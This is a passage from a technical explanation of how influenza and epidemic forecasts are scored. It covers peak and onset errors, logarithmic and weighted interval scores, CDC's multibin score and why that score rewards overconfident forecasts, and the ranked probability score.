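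Biggerstaff and colleagues caution that the results can't show which method is best, because no team got every feature right and the teams differed in both their data and their models. The challenge also covered only one season. The paper lists the lack of common standards for evaluating forecasts among the barriers to using them. CDC's later challenges scored probabilities instead of single values.

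### Six versions of one model

Tabataba and colleagues tested how much the choice of feature and error measure matters. They used six configurations of one SEIR model, which moves simulated people from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered. With each configuration, they forecast the rest of the 2013–14 season from successive weeks in each of the ten regions. They then scored eight features with six error measures: the three above, a symmetric percentage error, and the medians of the two percentage errors.

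For peak intensity in Region 1 (New England), Method 4, the best on most measures, had a mean absolute error of 2,991 cases, when the actual peak was about 1,025. Its mean percentage error was 290%, and Method 1's was 490%. A forecast that is too low can't be more than 100% off, so these averages come from forecasts that were far too high. Method 4's median error was 110%, so about half of its forecasts put the peak at more than double its true height.

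Different measures can rank the methods differently. Method 2 was fifth of six on four measures but second on the median percentage error, because a median is unaffected by the size of the worst errors. The six measures are not all independent, however. Each region has only one observed peak, so the percentage error is the absolute error divided by a constant, and the two measures must rank the methods identically within a region.

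To summarise the results, Tabataba and colleagues used what they call consensus ranking. They rank the methods on each error measure and average the ranks for each feature. In Region 1, where 1 is the best possible average and 6 the worst, this gives:

| Feature | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Method 4 | Method 5 | Method 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak intensity | 5.83 | 4.17 | 3.00 | 1.17 | 4.17 | 2.17 |
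| Peak week | 3.83 | 4.50 | 2.83 | 3.33 | 1.17 | 2.33 |
| Take-off value | 6.00 | 5.00 | 3.83 | 1.17 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Take-off week | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Intensity duration | 3.33 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| First week of that duration | 5.67 | 4.33 | 3.17 | 1.00 | 4.67 | 2.00 |
| Start of season | 6.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Speed of epidemic | 5.83 | 4.50 | 3.17 | 1.17 | 4.17 | 1.67 |
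| Average | 4.69 | 3.81 | 3.17 | 2.23 | 3.56 | 2.67 |

Method 1 is the best on take-off week and the worst on peak intensity, so a health department that wanted early warning of the surge would choose it. One that wanted to know the size of the surge would choose Method 4, which is the best on peak intensity but second worst on take-off week. The bottom row doesn't show this trade-off, because it only ranks Method 4 first.

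Ranking the methods by weekly error would have misled the first department, because the order is reversed for the take-off week in Region 1. On one-week-ahead forecasts, averaged over all ten regions, Methods 4 and 6 had the lowest percentage error (21%), followed by Methods 3 and 5 (25%), Method 2 (35%) and Method 1 (39%).

The average ranks in the bottom row also count peak forecasts twice. The speed of the epidemic depends on the height of the peak, and its ranks nearly match those for peak intensity, so Method 4 gets credit for its peak forecasts in both the speed and peak intensity rows.

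Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Method 6 takes first place on the symmetric percentage error for peak intensity with 0.896, against 0.899 for Method 4. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, left ranks out of their comparisons for this reason, and because a rank depends on how many methods are compared. Tabataba and colleagues acknowledge that ranks conceal these gaps and don't show whether a single method is good. They suggest first sorting methods into bands by their weekly percentage error, with limits at 50%, 100% and 200%, and ranking only within a band. If the same bands applied to peak intensity in Region 1, all six methods would be in the worst one.

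Across the ten regions, Method 4 no longer ranks first. Methods 3 to 6 have average ranks between 2.58 and 2.72, with Method 5 slightly ahead, and Tabataba and colleagues treat the four as equal. Ties make these averages hard to interpret. In Region 6, the average rank of the six methods is 1.75. It would be 3.5 without ties, so methods must often share first place there.

The study's second kind of ranking, horizon ranking, compares the methods separately on each forecast date. For Region 1's peak week, Methods 4 and 6 led for the first eight weeks, Method 1 led for the next seven, and Methods 1, 3 and 5 shared the lead for the eight after that. Method 5, the clear winner in the table, never led alone in these periods. Method 4 or 6 would have been the better choice for someone who needed to know the peak week early in the season.

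The rankings for timing are flawed because Tabataba and colleagues applied the symmetric percentage error to week numbers too. This measure divides the error by the average of the forecast and the observed value, so it favours late forecasts. If the peak is in week 7, a forecast of week 4 is three weeks early and has an error of 55%, while a forecast of week 11 is four weeks late but has an error of only 44%. The size of this bias depends on where the week numbering starts.

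The experiment shows that a method can predict one feature well and another badly, even when all six methods share one design. Because of that shared design, and because it covers only one season, the experiment can't show how often this happens among models of different kinds. The study was meant to demonstrate a way of evaluating forecasts, so its rankings are poor evidence for choosing a model.

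### Peak errors beside weekly error

Some recent work still relies on weekly error alone. *EpiCastBench* (2026), a collection of epidemic datasets for testing forecasting models, uses four measures that all average the error over time. *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025), on hand, foot and mouth disease, reports RMSE partly because it gives more weight to large misses around peaks. However, RMSE doesn't distinguish a predicted peak in the wrong week from one of the wrong height.

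Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, report errors in peak week and peak intensity alongside RMSE. They introduce EpiNode, which combines neural networks with an epidemic model, and compare it with existing methods on CDC's ILI data from mid-2022 to mid-2025. They trained the models on the first 70% of the weeks and forecast the rest, nearly a year, at once. The table shows results for Region 4, in the southeastern United States. The ± figures show how much the results varied across training runs of the same model from different random starts. RMSE and intensity errors are in the models' units, where 1 means everyone is infected.

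| Model | RMSE | Error in peak week | Error in peak intensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EpiNode | 0.0093 | 0 ± 0.7 | −0.018 ± 0.003 |
| KAN-ODEs | 0.0209 | 28 ± 10 | −0.055 ± 0.000 |
| ARIMA | 0.0216 | 28 | −0.057 |
| EARTH | 0.0219 | 28 ± 0 | −0.060 ± 0.001 |
| LSTM | 0.0224 | 3 ± 12 | −0.038 ± 0.032 |
| LatentODE | 0.0228 | 28 ± 17 | −0.059 ± 0.004 |
| NeuralODE | 0.0299 | 28 ± 16 | −0.060 ± 0.023 |
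| EINN-SIRS | 0.0302 | −14 ± 9 | −0.063 ± 0.009 |
| EINN-SEIRm | 0.0425 | 3 ± 13 | −0.018 ± 0.053 |

The same model ranks first on both RMSE and peak timing, but the two measures rank nearly all the other models differently. KAN-ODEs has the second-best RMSE, yet its peak is 28 weeks from the real one. Five models have that same 28-week error, which suggests that their curves have no real peak and that the highest value falls at one end of the forecast period. If so, they resemble the flat forecast in the invented season, which also did well on weekly error without predicting an epidemic. A tenth model, TimeMixer++, has the smallest error in peak intensity (−0.004) and is only a week off on timing, but its RMSE is higher than EpiNode's because it fits the rest of the curve less closely.

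EINN-SEIRm appears to be the opposite case, with the worst RMSE in the table but an average timing error of only three weeks. However, its errors vary by 13 weeks between training runs, so the average is probably small largely because early and late peaks cancel out. An average of absolute errors would have shown how far off a typical run was.

A model can forecast the peak well and the rest of the curve badly. On one of the study's simulated epidemics, which had several waves, LSTM had the best peak timing of the nine models in the table, with an average error of zero and a spread of half a week. It also had the second-worst RMSE, because its forecast went nearly flat and missed the later waves.

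The Region 4 comparison covers only one peak. Retraining a model shows how stable its forecasts are, but not how accurate they would be in another winter. EpiNode's forecasts were less accurate in Regions 7 and 10, particularly around the surge. Su and colleagues describe more irregular seasons and abrupt changes in peak height in those regions.

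## Scoring a probability forecast of the peak or onset

CDC introduced the logarithmic score to its challenge in 2014–15, according to Lutz and colleagues. The 2015–16 rules, set out in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, made it the only measure of accuracy. CDC still asked teams for a single best guess and told them to minimise absolute error, which means submitting the median. But the score depended only on the probabilities a team gave to each possible onset week, peak week and peak intensity. Teams can get these probabilities by simulating the season many times and counting how often each outcome occurs.

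### From simulated seasons to probabilities

Here are three simulated seasons of five weeks, all equally likely, with the mean and median for each week.

| Week | Curve A | Curve B | Curve C | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 333 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 600 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 600 | 333 | 300 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 300 | 150 | 100 |

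The forecaster first reads the feature from each curve, using the same rule that the evaluator will apply to the observed season. The curves peak in weeks 2, 3 and 4, each at 600 cases. With a baseline of 250, their onsets are in weeks 1, 2 and 3. She then sorts these results into bins and divides the number in each bin by the number of curves to get the bin's probability. She assigns a probability of 1/3 to a peak in each of weeks 2, 3 and 4, and a probability of 1 to the bin that contains 600 cases.

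Real forecasts use many more curves. Kramer and colleagues ran 300 for each forecast and sorted them into bins of one week for timing and 500 scaled cases for peak intensity. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* (Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky, 2019) used 6,000 draws. Its bins for the ILI percentage were 0.1 percentage points wide up to 13%, with one bin for everything above that.

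An onset forecast needs an extra bin for simulated curves that never meet the three-week rule. Suppose 30 of 100 curves have no onset, 35 have one in week 50, 25 in week 51 and 10 in week 52. The forecast gives "no onset" a probability of 0.3. If the forecaster dropped those 30 curves and divided by the remaining 70, week 50 would get 0.5 instead of 0.35, and the forecast would give an epidemic a probability of 1.

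Kramer and colleagues never removed single curves, but they did remove forecasts in which "no onset" was the most likely outcome. This rule can remove a forecast in which an epidemic is more likely than not. If "no onset" has a probability of 0.3 and five different weeks have 0.14 each, the rule removes the forecast even though the probability of an onset is 0.7.

The simulated curves should also vary in the weeks that CDC has already reported, because CDC revises its figures. Osthus and colleagues replaced each reported value with a mixture of that value and a simulated one, giving the simulated value a weight of (0.75/n)², where n is the number of weeks since CDC first published the figure. This weight is 56% after one week, 14% after two and under 1% after eight. Without such a step, a forecaster whose data peak at 4.1% one week and show 4.0% the next would be certain that the first week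 was higher, even though a small revision could reverse the order.

### Why weekly summaries lose the peak

All three curves in the table peak at 600, yet their weekly mean peaks at 400 and their weekly median never exceeds 300. Adding more weekly quantiles would not help, because they don't show whether the high values in different weeks belong to the same curve. (A quantile is the value that an outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding, so the median is the 50% quantile.)

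*Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with an invented island of one million people. The island's epidemiologists know everything about a new virus except when it will arrive, so their simulated epidemics differ only in starting date. The islanders use the weekly summary to prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, but every simulated curve peaks above 4,000.

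The same thing happened with 500 simulated curves that the Danish COVID-19 forecasting group made in 2020. These projected daily hospital admissions from May to October if people stopped social distancing. If the curves had never crossed, a quarter would have peaked above the 75% quantile for the day, but 67% did. The figure was 54% under a moderate assumption about distancing and 38% under the most optimistic one, so the size of the problem depends on how much the curves cross.

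Juul and colleagues recommend counting whole curves instead, which works for duration as well as peaks. If half the curves have at least 300 new patients a day for 20 consecutive days, the chance of such a surge is 50%. If some curves have more weight than others, the forecaster adds up the weights of the curves that show the surge.

In a pilot for 2025–26, CDC let teams submit 100 simulated curves for each location and asked that each curve follow a single path from week to week. The curves run only three weeks past the current one, which is too short to show the season's peak, and CDC asks for the peak separately. For a new disease with no regular season, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) suggests forecasting the highest weekly value within a moving window of weeks.

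### The logarithmic score

Once the season is over, the evaluator finds the bin that contains the observed value and takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to it:

score = ln(p)

If week 3 turns out to be the peak, the forecast from the three curves scores ln(1/3) = −1.10. The score doesn't depend on how the remaining two-thirds is spread over other weeks, so it would be the same with that probability on weeks 2 and 4 or on weeks 10 and 20. For several seasons CDC used a multibin version that also counted the probability in nearby bins.

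Few people can judge whether −1.10 is good. Evaluators of the CDC challenges therefore convert the average score to forecast skill:

skill = exp(average score)

For a single forecast, the skill is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, here 0.33. For several forecasts, it is the geometric mean of those probabilities, which falls sharply if any of them is small. A team that gave 0.9 to the actual outcome in one forecast and 0.1 in another has a skill of 0.3, the same as a team that gave 0.3 in both.

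The evaluator must average the scores before converting them. Converting first gives the ordinary mean of the probabilities, which is 0.5 for the first team and 0.3 for the second. This amounts to awarding points equal to the probability, which is not a proper score.

A forecast that spreads its probability evenly is a useful baseline. Over the 33 weeks from week 40 to week 20, it gives each week a probability of 1/33, so it scores −3.50 and has a skill of 0.03. Over the 131 bins that Osthus and colleagues used for peak intensity, it scores −4.88 and has a skill below 0.01. A team can therefore have a lower skill for peak intensity than for peak week just because peak intensity has more bins.

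The score also depends on bin width. Halving every bin lowers the score of a forecast that is smooth across each bin by about ln 2, or 0.69. Most forecasts lose about the same amount, so their ranking changes little, but scores from studies with different bins are not comparable.

### Zeros and missing forecasts

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a single forecast that gave the observed outcome a probability of zero would leave a team without a usable average score. CDC therefore scored such forecasts as −10. Osthus and colleagues used −10 as the minimum for all scores, which gives a probability of zero the same score as a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

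A single zero still lowers a team's skill a lot. A team that gives the outcome a probability of 0.5 in each of ten forecasts has a skill of 0.50. If it gives zero in one of the ten, its skill drops to 0.20. With a floor of −5 instead, its skill would be 0.33, so the choice of floor can affect the ranking of teams that occasionally give the outcome a probability of zero.

Bracher and colleagues point out that the floor makes the score improper. If a forecaster thinks a week has less than about a 1-in-8,000 chance, she can improve her expected score by reporting zero and moving that probability elsewhere. The gain is tiny, because even if she could do this for nearly all of 131 bins, she would move less than 2% of her probability.

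Forecasts made from fewer simulated curves are more likely to give zero probability to a possible outcome. With 300 curves, the smallest probability above zero is 1/300, which scores −5.70, while a probability of zero scores −10. If a model's true probability of a peak in some week is 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 curves will peak then. If the peak did fall in that week, the forecast would score −10 instead of about −5.3, just because of chance in the simulation.

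Forecasters can protect themselves by reserving a little probability for outcomes that no curve produced. Spreading 1% evenly over the 33 weeks lowers the score by only 0.01 when the model is right, and a complete miss then scores −8.1. Spreading 5% lowers the score by 0.05, and a complete miss scores −6.5. The forecast is also more honest this way, because a model can be wrong in ways its simulations don't cover.

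The reference forecast in the European study had no such protection. Kramer and colleagues gave each outcome a probability equal to its share of the other seasons for that country and type of influenza. The average scores were −7.95 for peak week, −7.79 for peak intensity and −7.45 for onset week. The data allowed at most seven other seasons, so an outcome that had occurred in any of them would score at least ln(1/7) = −1.95. About three-quarters of the peak week forecasts must therefore have assigned zero probability to the observed week. With a floor of −5, the average score for peak week would have been about −4.

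Kramer and colleagues found that their models easily beat this reference forecast, but they acknowledge that it did badly because there were so few past seasons. Spreading each past peak over the neighbouring weeks would have made the reference forecast harder to beat.

CDC also scored each missing forecast as −10. Spreading the probability evenly over all the weeks scores −3.50, so even a team with no information does much better by submitting a forecast than by submitting none. Suppose a team averages −1 over 30 forecasts and fails to submit three more. The missing forecasts lower its average to −1.82 and its skill from 0.37 to 0.16. Kramer and colleagues instead compared their two models only on forecasts that both had produced. This prevents missing forecasts from distorting the comparison of accuracy, but in a competition it would let a team skip the weeks it found hard to forecast.

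A forecast also got −10 if it was incomplete or invalid, for instance if its probabilities added up to more than 1.1. The margin allows for rounding, but it's large enough that a forecast whose probabilities add up to 1.1 gains up to 0.095 on every score unless the evaluator first rescales them to add up to 1.

### Peak intensity as quantiles

CDC still collects forecasts of the peak week as probabilities, but it now asks for peak intensity as quantiles. Bins work well for the ILI percentage, which stays within a narrow range, but are awkward for hospital admissions, which may peak at a few dozen a week in one state and in the thousands in another.

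The logarithmic score can't be calculated directly from quantiles, because they don't give the probability of each value. Bracher and colleagues considered estimating the score but saw no good way to do so for values outside the widest interval. With a 98% interval and more than 50 states and territories, even a perfect model would have about one value outside the interval every week.

They recommend the weighted interval score (WIS), which *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) applies to weekly hospital admissions. It uses the median and a set of central intervals. A 90% interval, for example, runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. Each interval has its own score, in which l and u are its lower and upper ends, y is the observed value, and α is the probability that the forecast puts outside the interval:

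- if y is inside the interval: u − l
- if y is below it: (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y)
- if y is above it: (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u)

A narrow interval therefore scores well if it contains the observed value. The penalty for a miss grows with its distance, and it grows faster for a 90% interval than for a 50% one. The WIS combines the K intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

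Suppose a forecast of peak intensity has a median of 500, a 50% interval of 400 to 650 and a 90% interval of 300 to 900, and the observed peak is 700.

| Part of forecast | Calculation | Result | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 700 − 500 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 50% interval | 250 + 4 × 50 | 450 | 0.25 | 112.5 |
| 90% interval | 600 | 600 | 0.05 | 30 |

The contributions add up to 242.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 97. Of this, 37 comes from the width of the intervals and 60 from forecasting too low.

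The WIS is in the same units as the data, here cases. For a point forecast, it equals the absolute error. The next table compares the forecast above with a point forecast of 500 and with a narrower forecast that has the same median, a 50% interval of 480 to 520 and a 90% interval of 450 to 550.

| Observed peak | WIS of wide forecast | WIS of narrow forecast | Error of point forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
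| 500 | 37 | 6 | 0 |
| 700 | 97 | 178 | 200 |
| 950 | 267 | 428 | 450 |

The narrow forecast scores better if the peak is 500, but it scores worse by a much larger margin if the peak is higher. Real evaluations use more intervals. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, asked for 11, from 10% to 98%. With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which uses the whole forecast distribution.

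The logarithmic score and the WIS can rank two forecasts differently when both miss badly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first has the better logarithmic score (−9.37 against −9.69) because it gave slightly more probability to exactly 190. The second has the better WIS (88 against 104) because its quantiles are closer to 190.

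If the count were hospital beds, the second forecast would have been more useful, because a hospital that prepared for the forecast's 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the second and 118 with the first. Both numbers are far too low. Bracher and colleagues accept that the harsher logarithmic score may be better where a single badly wrong forecast has severe consequences.

### Locations of different sizes

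The WIS grows with the size of the values being forecast. If every value in the worked example were ten times larger, the WIS would be 970, although the forecast would be equally good in relative terms. The largest states therefore have the most influence on an average over all states.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) proposes taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the observed value before calculating the WIS. (This differs from the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of a probability.) The WIS in the worked example is then 0.17 whether the peak is 700 or 7,000.

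The change can reverse a ranking. Here are two sets of point forecasts for the peaks of a large and a small state:

| | Observed peak | Forecast A | Forecast B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large state | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Small state | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Mean absolute error | | 600 | 1,000 |
| Mean absolute error of the logarithms | | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Forecast A has the lower error in number of cases because it is closer in the large state. Forecast B has the lower error on the logarithmic scale because forecasting 300 when the peak is 100 is a much larger relative error than forecasting 8,000 when it is 10,000.

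On this scale, forecasts of half and double the true peak have the same error. The forecaster who thought peaks of 300, 500 and 1,000 equally likely should submit the median, 500, rather than the 300 that minimizes expected percentage error. Like percentage error, this scale works for peak intensity but not for peak week.

Whether small states should count as much as large ones depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Bracher and colleagues argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should receive a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. That makes sense for a national agency concerned with total burden, but a health department in a small state would learn little from an average that California and Texas dominate. Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts on the logarithmic scale as well as the ordinary one.

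A logarithmic scale also gives quiet periods more weight. When Bosse and colleagues applied it to weekly COVID-19 forecasts from Europe, the ranking of the models changed. The logarithmic scale penalized forecasts that kept rising after a peak less than the ordinary scale did, and it penalized forecasts that missed the start of a new wave more. It may therefore be a poor choice for scoring weekly values if the evaluator cares mainly about peaks. For peak intensity itself, the logarithmic scale gives a mild season as much influence as a severe one.

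If the evaluator calculates the WIS first and then takes its logarithm, the result is no longer a proper score. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident forecasts received the best scores this way.

Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators usually add 1 to every value before taking logs. This has little effect on values above 5, but in a very small state a trivial miss can still produce a large error. A forecast of no admissions when the peak is 2 has an error of ln 3 = 1.10, about the same as a forecast of 2,000 in a large state where the peak is 6,000. Adding 10 instead of 1 reduces the small state's error to 0.18 and barely changes the large state's.

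## Giving credit for a near miss

The ordinary logarithmic score counts only the probability assigned to the bin that contains the observed value. If the season peaks in week 10, a team that was certain of week 9 and a team that was certain of week 20 both score −10. In 2015–16 CDC began to give credit for near misses by also counting the probability in neighbouring bins.

McGowan and colleagues explain that the aim was to make scores less sensitive to revisions of the surveillance data, which can change the observed value after teams have submitted their forecasts. Supporters of the score also argued that small misses matter little. A hospital that has prepared for a peak in week 9 is not much worse off if the peak comes in week 10.

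### The multibin score

If i is the observed bin and d is the number of neighbours that count on each side, the multibin score is:

score = ln(p(i−d) + … + p(i) + … + p(i+d))

In 2015–16, d was 1 for every target. CDC gives the example of a forecast with probability 0.2 that the season starts in week 44, 0.3 for week 45 and 0.1 for week 46. If the season starts in week 45, the forecast scores ln(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = −0.51, compared with an ordinary score of ln(0.3) = −1.20. If the observed bin was the first or last, CDC added up the probabilities in the first three or last three bins.

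CDC later widened the tolerance for the ILI percentage. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* describes the scoring system for 2016–17 to 2018–19, which counted probability assigned to the five bins on each side of the observed percentage. The bins were 0.1 percentage points wide, so forecasts of peak intensity got credit for probability within about half a percentage point of the observed peak. The tolerance for onset week and peak week stayed at one week.

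This tolerance, like the one in CDC's first challenge, is more lenient when the peak is low. *Accurate influenza forecasts* notes that forecasts tend to score lower in higher-magnitude seasons under this system.

The multibin score reduces the effect of small revisions to the data. Suppose a forecast gives the peak a probability of 0.6 for week 9, 0.3 for week 10 and 0.1 for week 11. The first data put the peak in week 9, and a revision then moves it to week 10. The ordinary score falls from −0.51 to −1.20, while the multibin score rises only from −0.11 to 0.

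But the multibin score still drops suddenly at the edge of the tolerance. A forecast that is certain of week 9 scores 0 if the peak is in week 10 and −10 if a revision moves the peak to week 11. The ordinary score has the same drop one week earlier.

### Why the score rewards overconfidence

Johannes Bracher argued in a 2019 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the multibin score is not proper, which means a forecaster can expect to score better by reporting something she doesn't believe. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight* (Bracher, 2021) gives the full argument.

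The proof starts by "blurring" the forecast, which means replacing each bin's probability with the average over that bin and its d neighbours on each side:

blurred p(t) = [p(t−d) + … + p(t) + … + p(t+d)] / (2d + 1)

The sum in brackets is the one that the multibin score uses. The score can therefore be rewritten as:

multibin score = ln(blurred p(i)) + ln(2d + 1)

The last term is the same for every forecast. It is ln 3 = 1.10 for the timing targets and ln 11 = 2.40 for the percentage with five bins on each side. The multibin score is thus the ordinary logarithmic score of the blurred forecast, plus a constant. (Bracher assumes that the forecast gives no probability to the d outermost bins at either end, so that the blurred probabilities still add up to 1. Adding empty bins makes this true of any forecast.)

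Since the ordinary score is strictly proper, a forecaster gets the best expected score when the blurred forecast matches her belief. If she reports her belief, blurring makes it too wide. She can expect a better score by submitting a narrower forecast that blurring will widen to match her belief.

In Bracher's first example, a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely to fall in week 3, 4 or 5. If she reports these probabilities, she scores 0 when the peak comes in week 4 and ln(2/3) = −0.405 when it comes in week 3 or 5, because one of her three weeks is then more than a week from the peak. Her expected score is −0.270. If she instead claims to be certain of week 4, she scores 0 in all three cases, because each is within one week of her forecast.

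Under the ordinary score, that claim would do much worse than her honest report. The honest report would score −1.10 whichever of the three weeks turned out to be the peak. The claim of certainty would score −10 two times out of three, for an expected score of −6.67.

The table shows all four of Bracher's examples, with d = 1.

| | Belief about the peak week | Report with the best expected score | Expected score of honest report | Expected score of best report |
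| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3 each for weeks 3, 4 and 5 | week 4 for certain | −0.270 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12 for weeks 2 to 6 | 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for weeks 3 to 5 | −0.447 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for weeks 2 to 6 | 1/2 each for weeks 3 and 5 | −0.637 | −0.462 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05 and 0.025 for weeks 2 to 6 | 0.91 for week 3 and 0.09 for week 5 | −0.417 | −0.256 |

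The second report is only a narrower version of the forecaster's belief, but the third and fourth would mislead anyone who used them. In the third example, she thinks week 4 is the most likely peak but reports that it is impossible. In the fourth, she thinks there is a 60% chance of a peak in week 2, yet her best report gives that week no probability and puts 91% on week 3. A hospital that relied on this report would probably have its extra staff ready a week late.

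The strategy is risky for a forecaster whose beliefs are too narrow. If the peak in the first example came in week 2, which she had ruled out, her honest report would score −1.10 and her claim of certainty would score −10. A forecaster who allows for such surprises has to assign some probability to weeks she considers unlikely, so she has less to gain from sharpening her forecast.

### A test on real forecasts

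Bracher tested the strategy on the national forecasts submitted in 2016–17 by Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose model had performed well over several years. He treated each submitted forecast as the team's true belief, calculated the report with the best expected multibin score, and scored both against what happened. The skill columns convert the average scores to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Target | Score as submitted | Score after sharpening | Skill as submitted | Skill after sharpening |
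| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onset week | −0.39 | −0.33 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Peak intensity | −0.62 | −0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

All seven scores improved. The gains for the three seasonal features are weak evidence on their own, because the season had only one onset and one peak. If either had come at another time, the sharper forecasts could have scored worse. The week-ahead forecasts were scored against many different outcomes, and their scores also improved, as expected from the proof.

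Gains of this size could decide a close contest. In the 2015–16 challenge, the top two models for national peak intensity were about 0.01 apart in average score, less than the 0.03 that Los Alamos would have gained on that target. The top two models were much further apart for peak week (0.20) and onset week (0.53), so sharpening alone would probably not have changed the winner on those targets.

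The altered forecasts also looked odd. One of the team's onset forecasts had a single most likely week, but the sharpened version had several peaks, the highest of them a week away from the original peak. For the ILI percentage, the sharpened forecasts consisted of spikes with gaps between them, because a spike can earn credit when the true value falls in any bin within half a percentage point. Bracher doubts that public health experts could use such forecasts.

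He also strongly doubts that any team set out to game the score. But teams often tune their models by trying different settings on past seasons and keeping those that score best. If they tune on the multibin score, they may produce overconfident forecasts without knowing why. Brooks and colleagues, whose team took part in the challenges, avoided much of this risk by using the ordinary score to set the weights in their combined forecast and to do most of their internal evaluation.

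### The reply and the change of rule

Nicholas Reich and colleagues replied to Bracher's letter with *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability* (2019), which discusses how useful different scoring rules are in public health. In an earlier study of several seasons of influenza forecasts, they had acknowledged that the multibin score was improper but defended it as a measure of "accuracy of practical significance".

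The multibin score has the advantage of being easy to interpret. Suppose a forecast gives the true peak week a probability of 0.25 and the weeks on either side 0.2 each. Its skill is 0.25 under the ordinary score, which a health official might take as a sign of a poor forecast. Under the multibin score its skill is 0.65, which the official can read to mean that the forecast gave a 65% chance of the peak falling within a week of when it did.

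Average scores are harder to interpret this way. An average of −0.5 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 61%, which is not the share of forecasts that were right. Pei and Shaman (2020), in *Aggregating forecasts of multiple respiratory pathogens supports more accurate forecasting*, describe the same score as implying a correct forecast about 61% of the time.

Bracher suggests ranking teams by a proper score such as the ordinary logarithmic score, which rewards honest forecasts, and publishing a more intuitive measure beside it for public health officials. Teams then have little reason to distort their forecasts, as long as the second measure doesn't affect the ranking.

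CDC went back to counting a single bin in 2019–20. *Accurate influenza forecasts* attributes the change to Bracher's work and the response to it. Osthus (2022), in *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, points out that a competition's choice of targets and scores influences how teams build their models. A proper score at least gives teams no incentive to tune their models towards overconfidence.

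The change makes it hard to compare results across seasons. Bracher lists a dozen studies that used the multibin score, and no fixed correction converts their results to the ordinary score:

- A forecast that is certain of the correct week scores 0 under both rules.
- A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the correct week and its neighbours gains 1.10 under the multibin rule.
- A forecast that is certain of the week next to the correct one rises from −10 to 0.

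The multibin score also raises the benchmark set by an uninformed forecast. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over 33 weeks has a skill of 0.09 under the multibin score, against 0.03 under the ordinary one, when the peak is away from the edges of the season. For peak intensity, with 131 bins and five neighbours on each side, the skill is 0.08 instead of 0.008. A fair comparison between an older season and a newer one therefore requires scoring the submitted probabilities from both by the same rule.

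A proper score does not remove every reason to misreport. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a contest won by the highest total score can reward dishonest forecasts however many events it covers, because a team that cares only about winning tries to beat its rivals rather than maximise its expected score. Suppose two teams both believe there is a 55% chance of a peak in week 5 and a 45% chance of one in week 6. If both report this, they tie, but if one reports 56% and 44% instead, it wins outright whenever the peak falls in week 5.

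### The ranked probability score

An evaluator can give credit for near misses and still use a proper score. A simple way is to keep the logarithmic score but widen the bins to, say, three weeks each. The score stays proper because the bins don't overlap, unlike the multibin score's moving windows. But if one bin ends with week 3 and the next begins with week 4, a forecast that puts all its probability on week 3 gets no credit when the peak comes in week 4.

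The ranked probability score avoids this by measuring how far the probability lies from the observed outcome. For each week k, it compares the forecast probability that the peak has come by then with what happened:

ranked probability score = Σ (P(k) − O(k))²

Here P(k) is the sum of the forecast probabilities up to and including week k. O(k) is 0 for weeks before the observed peak and 1 from that week on. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

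If the peak is in week 10 and a forecast gives probability 0.2 to week 10 and 0.8 to week 11, then at week 10 the forecast's cumulative probability P is 0.2. O is already 1 because the peak has occurred, so that week adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. From week 11 on, P and O are both 1, so the total stays at 0.64. If the forecast puts the 0.8 on week 20 instead, each of the ten weeks from 10 to 19 adds 0.64, for a total of 6.4.

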